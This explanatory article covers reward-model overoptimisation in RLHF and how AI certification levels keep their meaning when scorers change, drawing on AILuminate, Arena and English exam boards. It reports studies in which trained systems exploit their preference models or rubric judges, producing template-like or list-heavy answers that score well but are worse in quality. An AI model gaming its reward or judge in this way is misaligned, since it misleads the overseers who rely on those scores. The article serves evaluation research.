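Bai and colleagues tested the robustness of preference models by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a model on each half. They used the first model to train a chat system and the second only to score it. The two models' average scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the second model's average was lower than the first's. A conversion from the first model's scores to the second's, fitted early in the run, would have been about right at first but would then have overestimated the second model's scores by a growing amount. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

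For their final systems, the researchers had crowdworkers compare versions saved at different points in training, and fitted Elo ratings to the choices. They also predicted the ratings by converting the preference model's scores to Elo points. The predictions were significantly too high, and the paper suggests three reasons:

- **Changed conversations.** The predictions came from single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' tests, the systems under comparison wrote all the assistant's replies.
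- **Differences that don't add up.** Adding several accurate score differences can overstate the total lead.
- **Model error.** The preference model may have overrated the trained system's replies.

To separate the possible causes of the overestimate, the researchers first scored the conversations that the crowdworkers had actually had, which accounted for a significant part of it. They then recalculated the ratings using only which reply the preference model scored higher, not by how much. The ratings changed little, so exaggerated score gaps were probably not a major cause. The rest seems to come mainly from replies that the model preferred and people didn't. The paper plots these differences but doesn't state their sizes.

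Some apparent damage from training may therefore come from testing on the wrong conversations. If a system will hold long conversations with users, the team needs anchor responses from conversations in which that system also wrote the earlier replies.

### What later work has found

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence when a language-model judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy lists of medical criteria, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether each response met them. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Anyone who converted scores by subtracting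 the early gap would have expected about 43% from the stronger judge at the end, but the actual score was about 28%.

Yang and colleagues argue that the gap's widening matters more than its size. If one judge were more lenient by a fixed amount, the two curves would stay the same distance apart. The test can't rule out that the stronger judge's errors changed as the responses changed, so the researchers also looked at the responses and found that they became increasingly template-like.

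Two scorers can also diverge while both are still rising. *MEND* (2026) reports scores for an image generator trained against PickScore, a scorer for generated images, and evaluated on another, HPSv3:

| Training updates | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.62 | −6.58 |
| 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 |
| 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 |

Each extra point on PickScore came with 3.8 extra points on HPSv3 over the first 50 updates, but only 0.65 over the next 150. A straight line fitted to the first 50 updates would have predicted a further HPSv3 gain of 2.4, but the actual gain was 0.41. The choice of scorer also matters. Training against a predictor of aesthetic ratings instead raised that predictor's score from 5.2 to 9.7, while the scores from all the other evaluators collapsed.

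A scorer's accuracy before training gives some indication of how well it will hold up during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria before training, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The researchers trained a system against each and looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The share of these that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Newly credited criteria would include many mistakes even without training, because any judge's random errors appear among them, so the rise in this share is better evidence of exploitation than its level.

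Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified setting, the true gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *σ* is the spread of true quality, *K* is the allowed divergence from the starting system, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, more optimisation can keep raising the preference model's score, but it can't raise this limit on real improvement.

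The researchers tested the role of *M* with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter preference model. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of ln *M*. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. For the smallest preference models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers selected and reweighted existing responses, so their results don't show how the limit applies when training produces new ones.

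### Why an independent scorer helps only partly

A team can detect much of this by scoring the trained system with a scorer not used in training. But if the two scorers have errors in common, the second will overrate the system too. Suppose A and B have the same error sizes as before, but half of each error's variance is common to both. B's average for the best-of-16 responses is then 1.87 instead of 1.25, while their true quality is still 1.25. A's average is 2.50, so the gap between the two scorers is only 0.62, half of A's actual overestimate.

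Two preference models can share errors because they started from the same language model or learned from the same comparisons. Bai and colleagues warned that their two models might fail in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both came from language models with the same pretraining data, so that experiment may have understated the problem. In their own experiment, they compared an evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the preference models with a general language model not trained on them. The general model's scores revealed more cases in which further training made the system worse.

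Combining preference models has the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores from five models with different pretraining runs, which gave better results than using one model. But some flaws survived because all five models rewarded them. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but about half of the system's answers did after it was trained against the average. Summaries doubled in length when the preference models were trained on people's preferences between summaries. When the models were trained to score factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

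Even a much stronger judge can miss the same flaws as the judge used in training if it uses the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges using the training criteria preferred the trained system to the original, while judges asked only about overall quality preferred the original. The trained system covered more of the required points but did worse on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. An independent check therefore needs different criteria as well as a different model.

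### Keeping a conversion usable

A team that uses a scorer to certify systems should not also use it in training, or in smaller decisions such as which of 20 training runs to release. Picking the run with the highest score is also selection, so the chosen run's score will tend to be too high. A retrained copy of the scorer is a poor substitute for keeping the original separate, because the copy shares most of the original's errors.

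The anchor set should include ordinary responses and responses from the optimised system, preferably from several stages of its training. The team can then fit the conversion separately on each group, as in the subgroup test for source systems. If optimised responses that score 2.5 on A average 1.2 on B, while the conversion fitted on ordinary responses predicts 2.5 on B, the team should not use that conversion for optimised systems. Plotting both scorers' averages during training shows roughly when the relationship changes.

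The team should also refit after every round of training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of collecting comparisons of the latest system's responses, retraining the preference model, and training the system again. A larger preference model replaced the annotators. The gap between the two models' scores narrowed over the rounds, most when they kept the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the system from its original version each time. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

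Gao and colleagues' formula suggests why retraining might not remove the whole problem. If a developer splits the same total drift across *k* rounds, and *α* and *β* stay constant, the final gain in quality increases by *βd* ln *k*. This offsets part of the decline from unfamiliar responses but doesn't change the *α* term, which includes the loss from selecting on random errors. Wolf and colleagues' combined dataset grew each round, which probably reduced those errors too.

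Wolf and colleagues also found that the distributions of the two models' scores moved apart again in heavily trained systems, even in later rounds when the averages were close. A conversion that is right on average can therefore be wrong for the highest scores, which selection and training depend on most.

Human raters should therefore compare or grade a sample of the optimised system's responses from the top of the score range. Preference models are also least accurate at distinguishing between responses in this range. Bai and colleagues' final preference model matched the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on responses from their early systems, 70% on responses chosen by best-of-*n* selection, and 67% on responses from systems trained with repeated feedback. With 200 human comparisons, an observed preference of around 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small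 enough to reveal a large overestimate but not a small one.

These comparisons can also improve the next preference model. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one system using 44,000 comparisons of early responses and another using the same number split equally among early responses, selected responses and responses from trained systems. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second system. But comparisons used to train a preference model can't also check it independently, so the team needs to set some aside for refitting the conversion.

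## Setting certification levels and keeping them when the scorer changes

Unlike a threshold for single responses, a certification level applies to a whole system, and buyers may rely on it for years. During that time, the organisers will probably replace their scorer and some of their prompts, and competing systems will improve. How well the level keeps its meaning depends largely on how the organisers defined it.

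### Four ways to define a level

| Definition | If the scorer changes | If reference systems improve | If the prompts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, such as "averages at least 2.0" | The level needs a conversion | No effect | The average moves with the prompt offsets |
| Percentile, such as "outscores 80% of 20 reference systems" | The organisers rescore every system, and the result changes if the order does | The level becomes harder to reach | Every reference system has to answer the new prompts |
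| Win rate, such as "beats a stored response on 60% of prompts" | Offsets and units cancel, but a new bias towards long answers, for example, doesn't | No effect, because the stored responses stay the same | The organisers need new stored responses |
| Failure rate, such as "people reject at most 1% of responses" | No effect, if people do the judging | No effect | Harder prompts raise the rate |

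A mean score is easy to compute, but it changes with the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, scorer A averaged 1.6 on short prompts and 0.8 on long ones, or 1.2 on an equal mix. If the organisers make three-quarters of the prompts long, the average falls to 1.0. A system that held a level set at 1.1 would then lose it, even though the system had not changed. An average score can also hide rare failures, as the average cost can in safety training.

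A system's percentile depends on which systems it is compared with. A system that outscores 16 of 20 reference systems is at the 80th percentile. If the organisers replace four of those 16 with systems that outscore it, it drops to the 60th.

Win rates against stored responses become less informative as systems improve. A gain of 100 Elo points raises a 50% win rate to 64%, but a 95% win rate only to 97%. Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of this type, has GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. The best of the 72 models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data scores 0.79 out of 1, which leaves some room for higher scores, but these are mostly models from 2024.

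A failure rate judged by people costs the most to measure, but it is the only one of the four whose definition stays the same when the scorer changes. The rate can still shift if the people or their instructions change.

The three schemes described below set their levels on measures other than a preference model's scores, though an organisation could use those scores directly. MLCommons counts responses that break a written standard, Arena counts people's votes, and English exam boards use marks. All three still have to keep their standard the same when the way they measure it changes.

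### AILuminate's grades and its moving reference

MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, grades the safety of chat systems with a benchmark called AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, in which the system under test answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A group of language models then judges whether each response violates the standard. To train these evaluators, MLCommons had three people label each sampled response and used the majority label.

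The top grade depends on the percentage of violating responses. The others depend on how that percentage compares with a reference system's:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
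| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference combines the two best-scoring systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. Its rate is the higher of their two rates, so at least two such systems always earn "Good" or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard.

Suppose the reference system's rate is 1.0%. The next table shows three systems' grades in that case, after the reference improves to 0.5%, and with the original reference but a new evaluator that also flags 1% of harmless responses.

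| True violation rate | Reference at 1.0% | Reference at 0.5% | Reference at 1.0%, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Very Good | Good | Good |
| 0.8% | Good | Fair | Good |
| 1.8% | Fair | Poor | Good |

The better reference lowers every grade by one step, although the three systems haven't changed. The false alarms add about one percentage point to every rate, including the reference's, which pulls the ratios towards 1 and puts all three systems in the same grade.

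This matters because evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues have observed. They designed the evaluator to miss few violations, so it produces many false alarms. They argue that the reference system's rate has the same bias, which offsets much of the effect on grades. That is right if an evaluator multiplies every rate by the same factor, but not if it adds the same amount to each. The offset doesn't apply to the Excellent grade, because its limit is absolute. With the evaluator in the last column, a flawless system would have a measured rate of 1%, ten times the limit.

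MLCommons deals with changes mainly by restricting comparisons. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons of official results only within the same version and language, and require anyone who cites a grade to give the version and retrieval date. This prevents misleading comparisons, but a buyer still can't tell whether a system graded Good under version 1.0 would get the same grade under the next version.

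Developers can encounter a change of scorer even within version 1.0, because the official test uses a private evaluator while the offline practice test uses an open one such as Llama Guard. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page says the practice test should broadly have the same statistical performance, but a developer whose system is close to a grade boundary shouldn't rely on that.

According to MLCommons, the version 1.0 scale was still in use in June 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) had announced plans for a risk label that would summarise results for non-specialists, with specifications that are "iterative by design". Buyers will find it easier to overlook the version behind a label as the label gets simpler.

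### How Arena anchors its ratings

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks AI models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. In its early months it updated Elo ratings after each vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the switch to a Bradley–Terry model, which gave much more stable ratings.

Like preference scores, ratings have no fixed zero, so whoever fits them has to choose one. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) sets one model's coefficient to zero. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among Arena's voters, sets GPT-4-0613 to 1000. *RSI Arena* (2026) sets the average of its own models to 1000.

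On Arena's leaderboard, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from 2023, has appeared at exactly 1114 with a margin of error of zero, which indicates that Arena fixes Mixtral's rating and measures the others from it. The published code for the leaderboard uses a different default scale, and the example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124. The two ratings have different zeros, so the 10-point difference between them doesn't show how much better Gemini is than Mixtral.

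The average rating is a poor anchor for a certification level because it changes when someone adds a model. Suppose three models are rated 900, 1000 and 1100, and someone adds a fourth rated 1300. Keeping the average at 1000 means subtracting 75 points from every rating, so the model rated 1000 drops to 925. Fixing one model's rating instead avoids this.

Fixing one model's rating sets only the zero of the scale, however. For example, a certification level of 1314 is 200 points above Mixtral, which corresponds to winning 76% of votes against it. If voters became less consistent and a system at that level won only 64%, its rating would fall to 1214, 100 points above Mixtral, and it would lose that level because the voters had changed.

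The anchor also has to stay connected to newer models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy allows it to retire older models from voting. Once an anchor is retired, a new model can be compared with it only through other models that faced both. Each link adds sampling error, and adding up the leads between linked models can overstate the new model's total lead over the anchor.

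The same problems arise when the votes come from preference models or language-model judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate ratings for each evaluator and each set of contestants, and warns against subtracting ratings from different arenas. Two evaluators that prefer quite different answers could both give a model a rating of 1200.

Arena also changes which votes it counts. On 12 May 2026 it began including votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that these chats had longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena found two new biases in the votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the earlier replies, and added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for them.

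One of Arena's measures for AI agents tracks how they handle failed computer commands. In October 2026, Arena replaced the rules that detected these failures with a language-model judge. Many models' scores shifted, and Arena said it would publish past scores recalculated with the new method, which would let people compare older and newer models on one scale. But Arena also changed the formula, from how quickly an agent recovered to how often its commands failed, so the published shifts don't show how much of the change came from the judge. Anyone running a certification scheme should change one thing at a time, or at least report the effect of each change separately.

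Votes between two answers can also fail to show a general rise in people's expectations. The ratings used by *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* count a verdict that both answers are bad as an ordinary tie, with half a win for each side. If voters started to call two answers bad that they used to call equally good, the ratings would stay the same, but a failure rate judged by people would go up.

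### How English exam boards carry grade boundaries

Exam boards in England write new papers every year, and 60 marks may be easier to get on one paper than on the next. The regulator, Ofqual, wants the standard of work needed for each grade to stay comparable (*Message to school and college leaders*, 2025), so the boards set new grade boundaries when marking is almost complete.

Comparative judgement is one way to find an equivalent boundary. Examiners read two pupils' scripts, one from each year, and decide which is better. Benton and Bramley prefer this to asking whether a script deserves a particular grade, partly because examiners can do it without seeing the marks. A Bradley–Terry model then puts the scripts from both years on one scale of quality, *q*. Suppose the fitted lines for a script with *m* marks are

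$$q_{\text{old}} = 0.08\,(m-60), \qquad q_{\text{new}} = 0.08\,(m-55)$$

If the old boundary was 60 marks, the equivalent on the new paper is 55, because both have a quality of zero.

Ofqual piloted such methods in 2018 and 2019, hoping to help exam boards detect real changes in performance (*Improving awarding*). In autumn 2020, the exam board OCR used comparative judgement as its main evidence for grade boundaries in three qualifications, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Exam board uses comparative judgement to help set GCSE grade boundaries*. OCR ran a separate exercise for each paper, and *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient* examines what would have happened with only one per qualification.

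The usual procedure still starts with statistics. Under Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and level 3 project outcome data*, the rules for 2026, examiners review pupils' work around the grade boundaries that statistical predictions suggest. Ofqual expects a board that thinks the quality of work has changed to give compelling evidence. But relying on predictions can make a real improvement look like an easier paper. Ofqual's *GCSE and A level grading* describes a separate check, the National Reference Test, which pupils at more than 300 schools take each year. Its English and maths questions have stayed consistent since 2017, so it can show whether a year group has really improved.

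A new exam paper is more like a new prompt set than a new scorer. When the prompts change, organisers of AI certification have an advantage over exam boards because the same system can answer both sets. If ten stored systems average 1.2 on the old prompts and 0.9 on the new ones, a certification level based on the mean score should fall by about 0.3. The stored systems must still run, so it helps to include open-weight models, whose files the organisers can keep.

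Comparative judgement is more useful when only the old responses survive. Reviewers can compare them with responses to the new prompts. RM Compare's *Using Comparative Judgement to keep exam grades fair when tests change* (2026) describes software that lets organisers choose the pairs, so they can concentrate on work near the boundary. Reviewers have to allow for one prompt being harder than the other, which is easier when the prompts are similar.

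### Fixed levels age and relative levels drift

A fixed level, such as a failure rate of at most 1% on a stated set of prompts, lets a buyer compare a system certified in 2024 with one certified in 2026. But once nearly every system reaches that level, it no longer helps buyers choose. This can happen quickly with tests of AI ability. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed 14 tests as "legacy", including a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025. Harder versions had replaced some of them, but scores on the harder versions aren't comparable with scores on the originals.

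Relative levels stay useful for choosing among current systems and give developers a reason to keep improving. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a Good as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. But the same word can stand for different failure rates in different years, and a relative level doesn't show whether the state of the art is safe enough. If the reference system violated the standard in 20% of responses, a system that did so in 15% would still get a Good.

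Whether a level should be fixed or relative depends on its purpose. The harm from a dangerous answer doesn't depend on how competitors perform, so a fixed failure rate seems the better basis for a safety certificate. For writing quality, many buyers mainly want to know which systems are among the best available, and a relative level shows this directly.

Organisers can combine fixed and relative limits. AILuminate already does this, with a fixed limit for Excellent and relative limits for the other grades. A scheme could also print the failure rate beside every relative grade and keep the reference system frozen until the next version. Buyers could then distinguish a system that earned Good with a failure rate of 0.8% from one that earned it with 0.3%. The rates would be comparable only if they were based on a common prompt set and consistent human labels.

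### A changeover procedure

When the organisers replace a scorer, they can use these steps to keep the levels as stable as the evidence allows:

1. **Restate each level in human terms.** If the old requirement was a mean score of 2.0, have people label responses from systems that scored close to 2.0. If they reject about 3%, the requirement becomes "people reject at most 3% of responses".
2. **Freeze an anchor set.** Store responses from several dozen systems, with human labels, and include plenty of systems near each boundary. Keep the set, like the certifying scorer, out of training.
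3. **Run both scorers on the anchor set.** Use half of the systems to find the cut-off on the new scorer that best matches each human criterion, and check it on the other half.
4. **Set the rule for borderline cases.** Do this before finding out which systems it affects.
5. **Publish the share of systems that change level.** Count moves up and moves down separately.
6. **Put the scorer's version and an expiry date on every certificate.** Old certificates can then remain valid for a stated period without anyone mistaking them for new ones.

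Step 5 needs the full cross-tabulation because the total can hide most of the changes. Suppose the organisers test 40 systems with both scorers:

| | Certified by the new scorer | Not certified by the new scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the old scorer | 18 | 2 |
| Not certified by the old scorer | 3 | 17 |

The number of certified systems rises only from 20 to 21, but five of the 40 systems, or 12.5%, change level. With so few systems, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 4% to 27%. The organisers should look at people's labels for those five systems. If the labels support the new result in four of the five cases, the new scorer is probably correcting old mistakes.

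As with rankings, a retrained copy of the old scorer provides a baseline. If retraining alone moves four systems to a different certification level, and switching to the new scorer moves about as many, the switch has caused little extra disruption.

### How many cases a level needs

A strict failure rate takes many human labels to support. If a system's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that *n* independent responses contain no failures is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This reaches 5% when

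$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If none of 299 responses is a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, *n* responses without a failure support a rate below roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

Allowing no failures at all is hard on good systems. If the organisers allow some, they need a larger sample for the same confidence, but systems that deserve to pass do so more often:

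| Failures allowed | Responses needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | Over 99% |

The organisers have to choose a row before testing. If they start with 299 responses, find a failure and then extend the sample until the system passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

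Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A system with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-response test. If a developer submits 20 such systems, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena had let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. A certification scheme should record every attempt and retest any version that passes on new prompts.

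The calculation also assumes that responses are independent. Suppose a sample has five responses to each of 60 prompts, and failures on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 responses then give about as much information as 100 independent ones, so a sample with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 3%.

Missed failures further increase the number of responses the test needs. If raters overlook 20% of failures, it needs 373 responses instead of 299. If a scorer does the checking and catches only 55% of failures, as Llama 2's safety threshold did on Meta's test set, it needs 544. The 544 figure assumes the scorer catches the same share of the new system's failures, so people still need to check some of the responses it passes.

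AILuminate's official test has 12,000 private prompts, so its 0.1% limit for an Excellent grade allows 12 violations. If the responses were independent and the evaluator made no mistakes, 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% would require at most six violations. The benchmark also grades each of the 12 hazard categories separately, with about 1,000 prompts in each, so the limit for Excellent in a category would be about one violation.

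### When a system is close to the boundary

After a changeover, a system's result has sampling error, and the new cut-off has an error of its own because the organisers estimated it from a limited anchor set. If the two errors are independent, their standard errors (*SE*) combine as

$$SE_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{sample}}^2 + SE_{\text{conversion}}^2}$$

Scorer B from the earlier example has scores with a standard deviation of 5.0. The certification level converts to a mean score of −0.5 on its scale, with a standard error of 0.15 from the conversion. A system answers 625 prompts and averages −0.05, with a standard error of 0.20, so it is 0.45 points above the level. Sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of 0.39, so the system appears clearly above the level. Including the conversion error raises the total standard error to 0.25 and the margin to 0.49, so the system might be below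 the level.

Testing the system on more prompts would reduce the margin, but the conversion error would keep it from falling below 0.29 even with unlimited prompts. The conversion error also affects every system in the same direction, so if the cut-off is 0.15 too high, it is too high for all applicants. Only a larger anchor set can reduce this error.

A grade relative to a reference system is also subject to sampling error in the reference's violation count. Suppose a system violates AILuminate's standard in 24 of 12,000 responses and the reference does so in 60. The ratio is 0.40, which earns a Very Good. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.25 to 0.64, so a Good is also plausible. This interval doesn't include evaluator error. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's error band can span several grades.

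Organisers could show this uncertainty. Arena publishes the best and worst rank that each model could have, given the confidence intervals of all the models. A certification scheme could similarly report a range such as "Good to Very Good".

If buyers need a single grade, the rule for borderline systems has to favour either users or applicants. Requiring the whole interval to be on the passing side of the boundary protects users but fails many systems that deserve to pass. Accepting any system whose interval reaches the boundary passes more of those systems but protects users less. For a safety level, the stricter rule seems right for new applicants.

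A system that already holds a level is a harder case, because a conversion error may be the only reason it loses that level. It could keep the level provisionally while people label more of its responses, with a fixed deadline for the final decision. Arena similarly marks a model's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes. Systems that would move up should get the same extra labelling, since otherwise the changeover would favour those already certified.
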